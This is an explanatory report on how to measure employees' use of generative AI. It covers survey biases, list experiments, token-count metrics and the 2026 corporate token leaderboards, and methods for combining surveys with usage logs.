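Researchers anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. The students answered two kinds of question, which the university paraphrases as "how frequently do you use AI?" and "how frequently do your peers use AI?" About 60% said they used AI themselves. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% said they believed the average student on campus used it.

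The students also reported using AI less often than they said other people did. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas says the most common answer for the students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other people was four to five days.

The researchers concluded that students under-report their use. To check this, they described the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked what might cause it. Many mentioned shame, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. One suggested that students feared being caught and expelled. Imas thinks the true share of users is much closer to 90% than to 60%, partly because of how often ChatGPT is open on students' laptops during class.

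The other explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. They hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it on their screens, but they don't notice the ones working without it. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, and the researchers acknowledge that something similar could be happening with AI. The 98 students' explanations are weak evidence either way, because they could only guess why other people had answered as they did. One of them thought a small number of heavy users had given everyone else the wrong impression.

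The wording may also create a gap even when everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose 60 of 100 students use AI and all 100 know this. Only 60 would say that they use it themselves, but all 100 could reasonably say that the average student does, since most do. The 90% is the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI, not an estimate of the share of students who use it. The answers about days per week are better evidence of a real discrepancy, although they fit either explanation.

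Asking students the same two questions about something nobody is ashamed of, such as using a spreadsheet, would help distinguish under-reporting from overestimation of peers' use. If students also said their peers used spreadsheets far more than they did, overestimation would be the more likely cause. The survey gives some reason to suspect that students under-report their AI use, but it does not show how much of the 30-point gap this explains.

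The result also can't be generalized to employees, because many courses forbid AI while many employers encourage it. In the podcast, Imas agrees with the presenter that the bias could be reversed at work. Employees who are encouraged to use AI but don't want to might overstate their own use, and would then report more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Imas has no data on this.

### Letting people hide their answer in a count

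A list experiment lets people report a sensitive fact without individually admitting to it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I worked past six o'clock" and "I ate lunch at my desk". The other group reads the same four plus "I used AI for my work". Respondents in both groups report only how many statements are true, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal which three.

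If the group with four statements averages 1.9 and the group with five averages 2.3, the difference of 0.4 comes from the added statement, so an estimated 40% of respondents used AI. If only 30% of similar people say yes when asked directly, some users are probably hiding their use. If 50% say yes, some people are probably exaggerating.

This calculation depends on three assumptions. The two groups must be alike, which random assignment ensures on average. Adding the fifth statement must not change how people count the other four. And people must count the AI statement truthfully, which they may not do if their total would reveal whether they used AI. A total of five shows that they did, and a total of zero shows that they did not. Researchers therefore choose four harmless statements that are rarely all true or all false for the same person.

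Careless respondents who pick a number at random also pull the estimate towards 50%, whatever the true figure is, because they average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, warn that methods meant to reduce social desirability bias can fail because they confuse respondents or make the subject seem more sensitive.

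A list experiment also needs a much larger sample than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question that finds 40% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. In a list experiment with 500 people in each group, the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin is about 12 points, so an estimate of 40% could mean anything from 28% to 52%. Reducing the margin to three points would take nearly 17,000 respondents.

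An older alternative, randomised response, uses chance instead of a list to protect each person. For example, respondents privately toss a coin and say yes on heads, whatever the truth, and answer honestly on tails. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 20 from the half who answered honestly, so the estimate is again 40%. Imas notes that this kind of protection works less well when people don't want to admit the behaviour even to themselves.

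A list experiment among Vietnamese undergraduates suggests that people can greatly underreport the most sensitive uses of AI. It estimated that almost three times as many students had cheated with AI as admitted it when asked directly. But cheating is much harder to admit than using a chatbot to summarise a report, so that ratio is weak evidence about ordinary use at work.

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI use among workers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of five percentage points, such an experiment would need about 12,500 respondents, roughly the number of employed people in three or four rounds of the RPS. It could show whether workers as a group hide or exaggerate their use, but not which workers do, because each person reports only how many items on a list apply to them.

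## How can depth of use be measured, and do token counts do it?

Asking workers whether they use generative AI does not show how deeply they use it, even if they all answer truthfully. Measuring depth requires information about the work as well as the tool, and counting the hours assisted measures only the time spent.

### Thin and rich measures

Researchers had trouble measuring depth of use with office software long before chatbots. *Reconceptualizing System Usage* (Burton-Jones and Straub, 2006) drew on 48 studies of how much people used computer systems and listed 14 broad kinds of measure. Researchers had mostly chosen these without any theory behind them. The paper defines use as a person employing features of a system to perform a task. A "lean" measure records only that someone used a system, or for how long. A rich measure also records how the person engaged with the system, what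 part of the task they used it for, or both.

One study compared thin and rich measures of use in an accounting exam that gave students 90 minutes to build an Excel model for deciding how to finance a purchase. Independent markers scored the work, and 171 students answered questions about how they had used Excel.

| Measure of use | What students reported | Variation in marks explained |
|---|---|---|
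| Duration (thin) | Minutes spent on the case | 9% |
| Absorption (rich) | How absorbed they were while using Excel | 18% |
| Features that fit the task (rich) | Whether they used Excel to compare data, test assumptions and draw conclusions | 22% |
| Absorption and features together | Both of the above | 26% |

Students who spent more minutes in Excel got lower marks, probably because struggling students took longer. They did all the work in Excel, so their time in the program was their time on the task. An employer who looked only at time might instead conclude that using Excel made people worse at the task. The test somewhat favours rich measures, because Burton-Jones and Straub picked questions they expected to predict performance, and students who felt they had done well may have given generous answers. But ratings of screen recordings of 46 students led to the same conclusion.

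The same difference arises with generative AI. Suppose two analysts each send a chatbot 20 messages in half an hour. One has it proofread a finished report, while the other has it clean the data, run the analysis and draft the findings. The second analyst uses the chatbot far more deeply, but both send the same number of messages and spend the same amount of time.

Burton-Jones and Straub suggest that logs may be better for measuring the system and the task, and questionnaires for the user's state of mind. But a chat log contains only the part of the task that went through the chatbot. For example, it may include a drafted summary but no record of how long the analyst spent on the rest of the report.

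### Seven candidate measures

| Measure | What it captures | A case in which it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per worker | How actively someone converses with the tool | One message gives an agent a day's work, while ten settle the wording of an email |
| Length of exchange | How long someone works on a problem with the tool | The tool keeps misunderstanding and the person keeps correcting it |
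| Range of features used | How much of the product someone has learnt to use | A new user tries every feature once during training |
| Share of a task handed over | How much of the work someone delegates | The person delegates a whole report, then rewrites it |
| Time an agent works unsupervised | How long the tool carries on without help | The agent repeats the same failed step all night |
| Output kept | Whether the result was good enough to use | The person keeps the output because they never checked it |
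| Tokens and spending | How much computing the use required | Someone uses the most expensive model to write emails |

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report several measures of depth of use for OpenAI's agent Codex. More than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% use "skills", which let people share instructions for complex workflows. Both indicate depth better than message counts do, because they suggest that people have reorganised their work around the tool.

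Such shares also depend on who has recently joined. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developer users at organisations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. If most newcomers make only simple requests, the share of users with skills could fall even if nobody used Codex less deeply than before.

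Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people requested. The share of individual users who made at least one request that, by their estimate, would take such a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. That is good evidence that people are attempting bigger tasks with Codex. But the measure includes anyone who made a single such request, whether or not the agent completed the task.

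A long exchange can reflect deep use, but it can also reflect repeated corrections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, examined tasks that coding agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of these tasks. If agents come to need fewer corrections, exchanges will get shorter while the amount of work delegated stays the same or grows.

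### How much of the work agents complete

In November 2026, a second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

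These percentages are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all their work. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of equal size each month. In the first month they delegate ten and agents complete five, a 50% success rate. In a later month they delegate 60 and agents complete 24, a 40% success rate. The success rate has fallen, but the share of all the work that agents complete unaided has risen from 5% to 24%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its rising success rates could reflect better agents, better choices of task or both.

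Anthropic rates how much autonomy users give Claude in conversations, and it has also published a figure that comes closer to measuring depth of use. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a large task counts for more than a small one. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself, and these may misstate how much of a task it did.

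OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each of eight hours, for every workday of human labour. By October, The Rundown AI reports, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours, which is possible because researchers run agents in parallel. Over two thirds of researchers had four or more running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Running time shows that agents work without constant attention, but this measure of depth would halve if the agents did the same work twice as fast.

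How much AI output people keep is the measure closest to what employers care about. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, recommends tracking how often people undo or substantially rewrite work that AI produced. But people sometimes keep bad output. Engineers at Meta told Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that careless AI-generated code appeared to have caused some service failures, so that code had evidently been kept long enough to cause them. Discarded output can also be useful, as when a quick prototype shows that a design won't work.

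Output kept measures the result of use rather than its amount, so it isn't a measure of use under Burton-Jones and Straub's definition. Burton-Jones and Grange model effective use separately in *Using Information Systems Effectively*. Employers need information about both the amount of use and its results, because people can delegate a great deal to a tool and get little from it.

### What tokens and spending measure

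Token counts are popular because every AI company already keeps them for billing. They also combine all kinds of use, from a one-line question to a week of agent work, in a single number. OpenAI converts its researchers' tokens into dollars at the list prices outside customers pay. The median researcher's daily use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and daily use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of this use has recently doubled about every month.

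For agent use, spending is the product of four quantities:

*spending = instructions × steps per instruction × tokens per step × price per token*

Only the number of instructions directly reflects what the person did. The agent and the software around it largely determine the number of steps and the tokens in each, and the choice of model determines the price. The median researcher's spending rose 62% between September and October. A 17.5% rise in each of steps, tokens per step and price would produce that increase with no extra instructions. OpenAI warns that more expensive models and changes in how models and agent software behave may explain part of the rise.

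Tokens and spending can also move in opposite directions. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents' repeated calls to models tripled companies' AI bills even as prices per token collapsed. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company says many users choose one of Anthropic's most capable models even for writing emails (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). A worker who switched to a cheaper model for those emails would spend less without using AI any less.

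Agents weaken the link between token counts and a person's own use because each step can require the model to reread everything that came before. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. If the task takes 40 steps, the total is 820,000, nearly four times as many, even though the person gave one instruction in both cases. Counting only output tokens, as Johnston and colleagues do, leaves out this rereading but still includes everything the agent writes.

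Token counts can include text that the user never sees. Many models produce reasoning tokens as they work through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, reasoning tokens inflated the totals that Google reported to investors as a sign of adoption. An employee who switches to a model that reasons at greater length will appear, by token count, to use AI more, even if they ask the same questions.

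Agents can also keep working after the person has stopped. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how one click in Codex sets up a daily briefing on the user's calendar and unread emails. A user who then went on holiday for two weeks could still generate tokens every day. Agents also start further agents, and OpenAI includes these when it counts how many agents a researcher is running.

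The effect on real token data is large. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generate across Codex and ChatGPT. Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work at OpenAI, but ChatGPT's 0.2% could still include many short conversations. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. The increase for legal employees does not imply that they do 13 times as much legal work or give 13 times as many instructions.

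OpenAI's breakdown of tokens by activity has the same limitation. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its researchers' agent output tokens, while research and infrastructure code makes up a large one. But a researcher could ask an agent about priorities every morning, getting a paragraph each time, and have it write thousands of lines of code in a single afternoon. Planning would then be the more frequent use but produce only a tiny share of the tokens.

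### The token leaderboards of 2026

In early 2026, several technology companies ranked their staff by token use. Using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive, became known as "tokenmaxxing". The rankings amounted to an unplanned test of how usage logs change when workers know that colleagues and managers can see their scores.

The best-known leaderboard was at Meta, where an employee independently built "Claudeonomics", named after Anthropic's Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, retells a report by the technology news site The Information. The board covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

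At about three quarters of a word per token, 281 billion tokens in 30 days is about 80,000 words per second. No person could have typed or read more than a tiny part of that, so the figure can't describe how much one person used AI in any ordinary sense. By itself, it doesn't prove cheating, because a large automated job could produce it honestly, and OpenAI's top user reached 210 billion tokens in a single week in March.

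It is also unclear what these tokens cost. Munis values the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. The same price would put Meta's total at about $300 million. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, although discounts could have reduced the bill to something over $100 million.

Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their scores, according to Munis and The Decoder. Engineers who spoke to Gergely without being named said that people near the top of the board were producing throwaway work, which was obvious to anyone who looked at their prompts. An unnamed engineer at Microsoft, which has had an internal leaderboard since January, described three ways of inflating the count:

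- asking AI questions that the company's documentation already answers
- having it prototype a feature that the engineer never intends to build
- using an agent for jobs that are much quicker by hand

This engineer wasn't trying to win. The aim was to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI".

Similar reports came from Amazon in May. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said employees had begun using an internal product, MeshClaw, to create agents that connect to workplace software. Some employees said colleagues were automating unnecessary activity to use more tokens. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, adds that Amazon had told staff their token use would not affect performance reviews, but several employees said they worried that managers were watching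 it anyway.

Meta's leaderboard went offline within two days of the first report. Its closing message gave the sharing of its data outside the company as the reason, and Meta told Munis that the employee had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev instead reports that Meta closed it over concerns about rewarding token use rather than impact. The closing message and Meta's statement are more direct evidence of the reason, though both also served Meta's interests. Amazon retired its board, KiroRank, after employees began using AI to raise their scores, and its leaders told staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

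LeadDev lists Microsoft among the companies that shut down their leaderboards, citing an email from an executive, Jay Parikh. He wrote that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" and warned that divisions would get targets and might face restrictions. The email shows a clear change of policy but, as quoted, does not mention closing a leaderboard.

### Why a rewarded log stops measuring behaviour

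Roytburg and LeadDev both connect these episodes to Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Workers really do use the tokens in the log, but their reasons for using them change. A worker can exaggerate in a survey by ticking a different box, but to exaggerate in a log they have to run the tool, and the record of a pointless request looks much like the record of a useful one.

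Suppose one engineer's work requires 10 million tokens a month and another's requires 2 million. Without a leaderboard, their logged token counts put them in the right order. If a leaderboard then prompts the second engineer to add 9 million tokens of throwaway prototypes, that engineer's count rises to 11 million, above the first's. The total grows by 75%, although neither engineer is doing more work with AI.

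Minimum spending targets distort a log differently. An unnamed engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that the company showed staff the minimum they were expected to spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could also look up what any colleague spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If enough people do this, the average keeps rising and the differences between workers shrink, so it gets harder to tell from the log whose work needs AI.

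None of these accounts shows how much of the recorded use was padding. They come from a small number of mostly unnamed employees, some of whom were describing colleagues, and people annoyed by a leaderboard may be more willing to talk to reporters. But the accounts are consistent across several companies, and the Microsoft engineer admitted to their own padding. Token counts from a workplace with a leaderboard are therefore unreliable for comparing workers, even if most of the tokens were for real work.

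### The case for targets

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are "rigid in how they do things" and that most won't try something new without an incentive. On this view, some waste is acceptable if it gets people to experiment. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company's leaderboard was really meant to increase use, because records of the work could help train Meta's next coding model. If the goal is activity itself, a token count measures it well.

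The online shopping company Shopify is the best example of a leaderboard that seems to have worked. It introduced one in 2025, when coding tools were weaker and many engineers had yet to try them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, checked what the highest spenders were doing, which would have made it embarrassing to inflate usage. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the spending was intentional. These cut-offs caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems. However, this account comes largely from Thawar, and nobody compared Shopify with a similar company that had no leaderboard.

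Some executives treat high token use as a sign of productivity. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker that profits when companies use more AI, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spends the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. The Decoder objects that nobody has published figures to support such claims. Even if Bosworth is right, an excellent engineer may find more good uses for tokens, in which case making others spend as much would not make them as productive.

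Luria himself gives one argument against targets, that people told to use more of a resource will use more of it. A low threshold, such as trying an agent on one real task, is enough to encourage experiments, but a leaderboard keeps rewarding token use long after the experiment is over. Jain argues that the mistake was letting "an onboarding metric" become a way to judge performance. But Amazon's experience suggests that promising not to judge performance by such a metric may not be enough if workers don't believe the promise.

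Many people in the industry hold a similar view. In LeadDev's survey for its 2026 report on AI, 58% of respondents said their organisation measures AI's impact by token use, but 57% called this ineffective for judging real value and 19% called it effective. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told O'Brien that the fashion for counting tokens resembles the old habit of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

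Constantin reports that by June 2026, companies including AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use because of its cost. Limits can also distort logs, but by lowering recorded use rather than raising it. An engineer who reaches the cap on the 20th of the month may do the remaining work by hand or through a personal account, so the employer's log will show the allowance rather than how much AI the engineer would have used without the cap.

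## How can surveys and logs be combined in one study?

Surveys and logs miss different things, so researchers learn more by collecting both from the same workers. They can then see where the two differ and can often find out why by asking the workers a few follow-up questions.

### Planning the study

Suppose a company with 2,500 employees wants to know what share of them used generative AI for their job last week. It should invite people from the payroll, because a list of licence holders would leave out anyone who uses only a personal account. Studies of existing users cannot answer this question. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, paired a survey with the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, but accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

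The company then needs one definition of use for both sources, such as "at least one request to a generative AI tool for your job". The survey instructions should exclude meeting summaries that appear without a request, and the analysts should remove them from the log. If the log has no message text, the analysts can't separate work from private use, so the survey should also include a question about whether people use their work account for private purposes.

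The survey and the log also have to use the same units and dates. Days of use are a good unit, because the log has dates and people remember days more easily than minutes. OpenAI's dashboard counts weeks from Sunday to Saturday, so a survey compared with it should name those dates instead of asking about "last week". Voncken matched every survey question on use to data in the exported histories, including sessions per week, minutes per session, time of day and kinds of task. The prompt-length categories were still ambiguous, which is a good reason to test the questions on a few people first.

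Researchers can link survey answers to logs by giving each employee a code and attaching it to both. The consent form should name the log. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, the follow-up form said researchers might "connect your responses to prior research records", but it did not specifically mention the ChatGPT histories that participants had donated earlier. An ethics board approved the study, but employees could feel misled by such wording if they later learned it covered their work accounts.

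Finally, the survey should ask separately about AI use that the log does not record, such as use through personal accounts, phone apps and other companies' chatbots. In an early study of Facebook use, *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, students reported an average of 145 minutes a day, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software did not cover phones, so it is unclear how much of the 119-minute gap was exaggeration.

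### Linked records, donated histories or group totals

Of these designs, only linked records can show whether a particular employee's answer matches the employer's log. They can also shorten the survey. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, the researchers got each person's job title and country from telemetry, so they had fewer questions to ask. The drawback is that someone has to hold a file connecting people's answers to their activity.

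Donated histories can include personal accounts and the full text of conversations, which makes them more revealing and more intrusive. To reduce the intrusion, participants in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a browser extension to review their Character.AI chats and remove sensitive passages before uploading them. Voncken went further by not linking histories to survey answers, because even scrambled identifiers can expose people in a small sample.

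Without the link, participants also lose the ability to withdraw their data after donating it. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request, because they kept no record of whose it was. Participants in a linked study can have their data deleted for as long as the researchers keep the key to the codes.

Researchers can compare groups without linking individual records. Henseke compared combinations of country and industry. In some, many firms reported AI but few workers did, perhaps because the AI ran in systems that staff never saw. In a smaller number, the pattern was reversed, which is consistent with workers using tools informally. Group totals can suggest these explanations but can't be used to test them, because they don't show which workers account for the gap.

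| Design | What it reveals | Cost in privacy | Participation in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked employer records | Whether each person's answer matches their log | A file connects answers to work activity | 14% of invited product managers answered and shared telemetry |
| Donated histories | What people did in one product, often with the text | Researchers receive private conversations | 27% of 2,884 eligible people donated a ChatGPT history |
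| Group-level comparison | Whether totals for a group are similar | Low, as nobody links answers to logs | 15.8% of JetBrains staff answered an anonymous survey |

For a company measuring its own staff, linked records are the best main source. A smaller group could also donate histories from personal accounts, which would show some of the use that the employer's log misses.

### When the two sources disagree

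Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 2,500 employees answer the survey and agree to the link.

| | In the log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report use** | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **Report no use** | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Use is 50% in the survey and 40% in the log. Counting everyone who appears as a user in either source gives 55%. The two sources agree about 800 people, and the other 200 could be misclassified for several reasons.

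| Group | What may have happened | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| 150 who only report use | They used a personal account, a phone app or another tool | Which tools did you use that week, and whose accounts were they? |
| | They used AI in an earlier week | On what date did you last use it? |
| | They exaggerated, or counted something that is not generative AI | What did you last ask it to do? |
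| 50 who only appear in the log | They forgot, or did not want to say | Do you remember using Copilot on that Tuesday? |
| | They used a work account for something private | Was that request for your job? |
| | A scheduled agent or another person used the account | Did you make the request yourself? |

These questions will not catch everyone, because a person who exaggerated once may do so again. A list experiment could still estimate how common exaggeration is.

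Suppose the follow-up finds that, of the 150 workers who appear only in the survey, 100 used personal accounts for work and 50 did not use AI that week. Of the 50 who appear only in the log, 30 had forgotten a real work request and 20 had used the tool privately. If the data on everyone else are correct, there were 350 + 100 + 30 = 480 users. The true share is then 48%, which differs from all three original figures.

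The company should also question some of the 800 people on whom the sources agree. Some of the 450 whom both sources count as non-users may use a personal account and deny it. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar problem with job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. A check of the adverts labelled remote found no problem, but the model had labelled some better-paid remote jobs as not remote. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Farahat's solution was to check a sample from both groups without telling the checker which label each advert had. Interviewers could likewise question a sample from each of the four groups of employees without knowing which group each person was in.

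### Correcting the reported share

When follow-up interviews with everyone are impractical, researchers can correct a survey result if they know how often people answer wrongly. Sensitivity is the share of real users who say they use AI. Specificity is the share of real non-users who say they do not. The standard correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for medical tests, is:

*true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

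If 30% of workers report using AI, sensitivity is 0.75 and specificity is 0.97, the true share of users is 0.27 / 0.72, or 37.5%. Among 1,000 workers, that means 375 users, about 281 of whom report use, and 625 non-users, about 19 of whom wrongly report it. The total is 300 workers reporting use, or 30%.

The log is an unreliable standard for calculating the survey's sensitivity and specificity because it misses use through personal accounts. In the invented company, 350 of the 400 people in the log reported use, a sensitivity of 0.875. Of the 600 people not in the log, 450 reported no use, a specificity of 0.75. With these rates, the formula changes the survey's 50% to 40%, which is the log's own figure. This calculation counts the 100 people with personal accounts as having answered wrongly. With the follow-up results, sensitivity is 450 / 480, or 0.94, specificity is 470 / 520, or 0.90,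 and the formula gives 48%. *Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (2024) likewise argues that incomplete tracking data are another imperfect measure, not a gold standard for judging surveys.

Sensitivity and specificity rates measured at one workplace may also be wrong for another. At the law firm in the earlier example, a quarter of users denied using AI, so sensitivity was 0.75 and specificity was 1. At the software company, one in six non-users claimed to use it, so sensitivity was 1 and specificity was 0.83. Correcting each firm's survey result with its own rates gives the true 40%, but correcting the law firm's 30% with the software company's rates gives 16%.

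Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest trying a range of plausible rates when no good validation data exist. The table does this for a survey in which 30% of respondents report use.

| | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity 0.65** | 36% | 44% | 45% |
| **Sensitivity 0.75** | 31% | 37.5% | 39% |
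| **Sensitivity 0.90** | 25% | 31% | 33% |

If all nine pairs are plausible, the study should report a range of 25% to 45% rather than a single estimate of 37.5%. The survey result can rule out some pairs. With a specificity of 0.65, a survey would count 35% of non-users as users, so it could find 30% overall only if users were less likely than non-users to report use. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90, the formula would give a negative share, which is impossible.

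Correction also adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues applied the formula to HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, and the estimated prevalence fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the study used to estimate specificity, which included only 32 people without HIV. A company that checks 30 non-users in detail would have the same problem.

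### How errors change the link with productivity

Employers often want to know whether people who use AI more also get more done. Random error in reported use makes that link look weaker than it is. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in health research, gives the formula:

*estimated slope = true slope × variance of real use / (variance of real use + variance of the errors)*

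Suppose each extra hour of AI use goes with one more finished task a week. If actual hours and the random errors in reported hours both have a standard deviation of two hours, each has a variance of 4, and the estimate is 4/(4 + 4), or half a task per hour. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Asking some workers the same question twice can show how large the random errors are, unless people make the same mistake both times.

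Wrong yes-or-no answers have a similar effect. In the example with 30% reporting use, about 94% of the people who say yes are users, and so are 13% of those who say no. If users finish ten more tasks than non-users, and the wrong answers are unrelated to output, the survey will show a difference of about eight tasks between people who say yes and people who say no.

Errors that depend on how much people use AI behave differently. The next table shows three invented workers who each finish one more task for every extra hour of real use.

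| | Tasks finished | Real hours | Everyone reports two hours too many | Heavy users overstate most | Answers drift towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| **Extra tasks per reported hour** | | **1** | **1** | **0.67** | **2** |

When heavy users overstate their use the most, the estimated link shrinks even though the answers contain no random error. Asking workers twice would not reveal this, because they would give the same answers. When light users overstate their use and heavy users understate it, the link looks twice as strong as it is.

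Errors in reported use that are related to the outcome can create a link where none exists. If three workers all use AI for four hours, but the most productive one says five and the least productive says three, AI will appear to raise output. Similarly, according to *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, people with lower well-being tend to overestimate their phone use, which exaggerates the association between phone use and poor mental health.

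The risk of bias is greater when use and productivity come from the same questionnaire, since an enthusiast may overstate both. In the JetBrains survey, for example, Agarwal and colleagues related the hours people said they had saved to their other answers about AI. Measuring output from company records would avoid this shared error. Replacing reported use with log counts may not help, because a productive worker who uses AI through a personal account would be counted as a non-user.

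Adjusting for other factors doesn't always solve the problem either. If a study controls for experience but measures it badly, the estimated effect of AI can be too high or too low. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* explains this problem for measurement error in general.

### Who agrees, and who changes their behaviour

People who agree to share their logs may use AI differently from those who refuse, though not necessarily more. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who had used chatbots for longer were more likely to donate their chats, but those who used them more intensively were less likely to. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of donating and then uses that estimate to correct the main results. This correction helps only if the first step captures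 the reasons people refuse.

This selection can occur even when researchers invite people at random. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic invited a random sample of its users, but women made up only 12% of the linked respondents. About 30% of survey respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The low share of women may partly reflect who uses Claude, but neither group of respondents resembles the workforce.

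An employer can compare survey participants with the whole staff because it has log totals for everyone. At JetBrains, 3% of survey respondents used no AI tool paid for by the company, which was consistent with the rest of the staff. In the invented company, 40% of participants appear in the log, but suppose only 30% of all 2,500 employees do. Among participants, 87.5% of those in the log and 25% of the others reported using AI. Weighting these rates to match the whole company lowers the survey result from 50% to 44%. This assumes that people who refused would have answered like participants with the same log status. That may be wrong if people with secret personal accounts are the most likely to refuse.

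People can also change their behavior when they know it is being logged, though in *How we browse* (2021) only two of 31 participants said they had altered their browsing while researchers tracked it. People have more at stake at work, and freelancers in Almog's study followed AI advice less often when an evaluator could see whether they did.

A usage target can inflate query counts. *When Less Is More* describes a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees' counts clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100 and revised its incentives, queries fell by 30%, and such queries made up about 90% of the fall. An analyst with only the total would have seen a large drop in AI use, although useful queries had barely changed.

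Researchers can limit such effects by studying records from before the company announced the project. Donated histories have this advantage, since people made the requests before anyone asked for their histories. However, using old logs for a new purpose raises a legal question for an employer.

### Rules on monitoring employees

The Information Commissioner's Office regulates data protection in the United Kingdom. Its guidance, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, explains that employers need a lawful basis for monitoring, and that consent is usually not a suitable one because workers may feel unable to refuse someone who controls their pay and promotion. Consent is suitable only if workers have a genuine choice and can withdraw it without harm.

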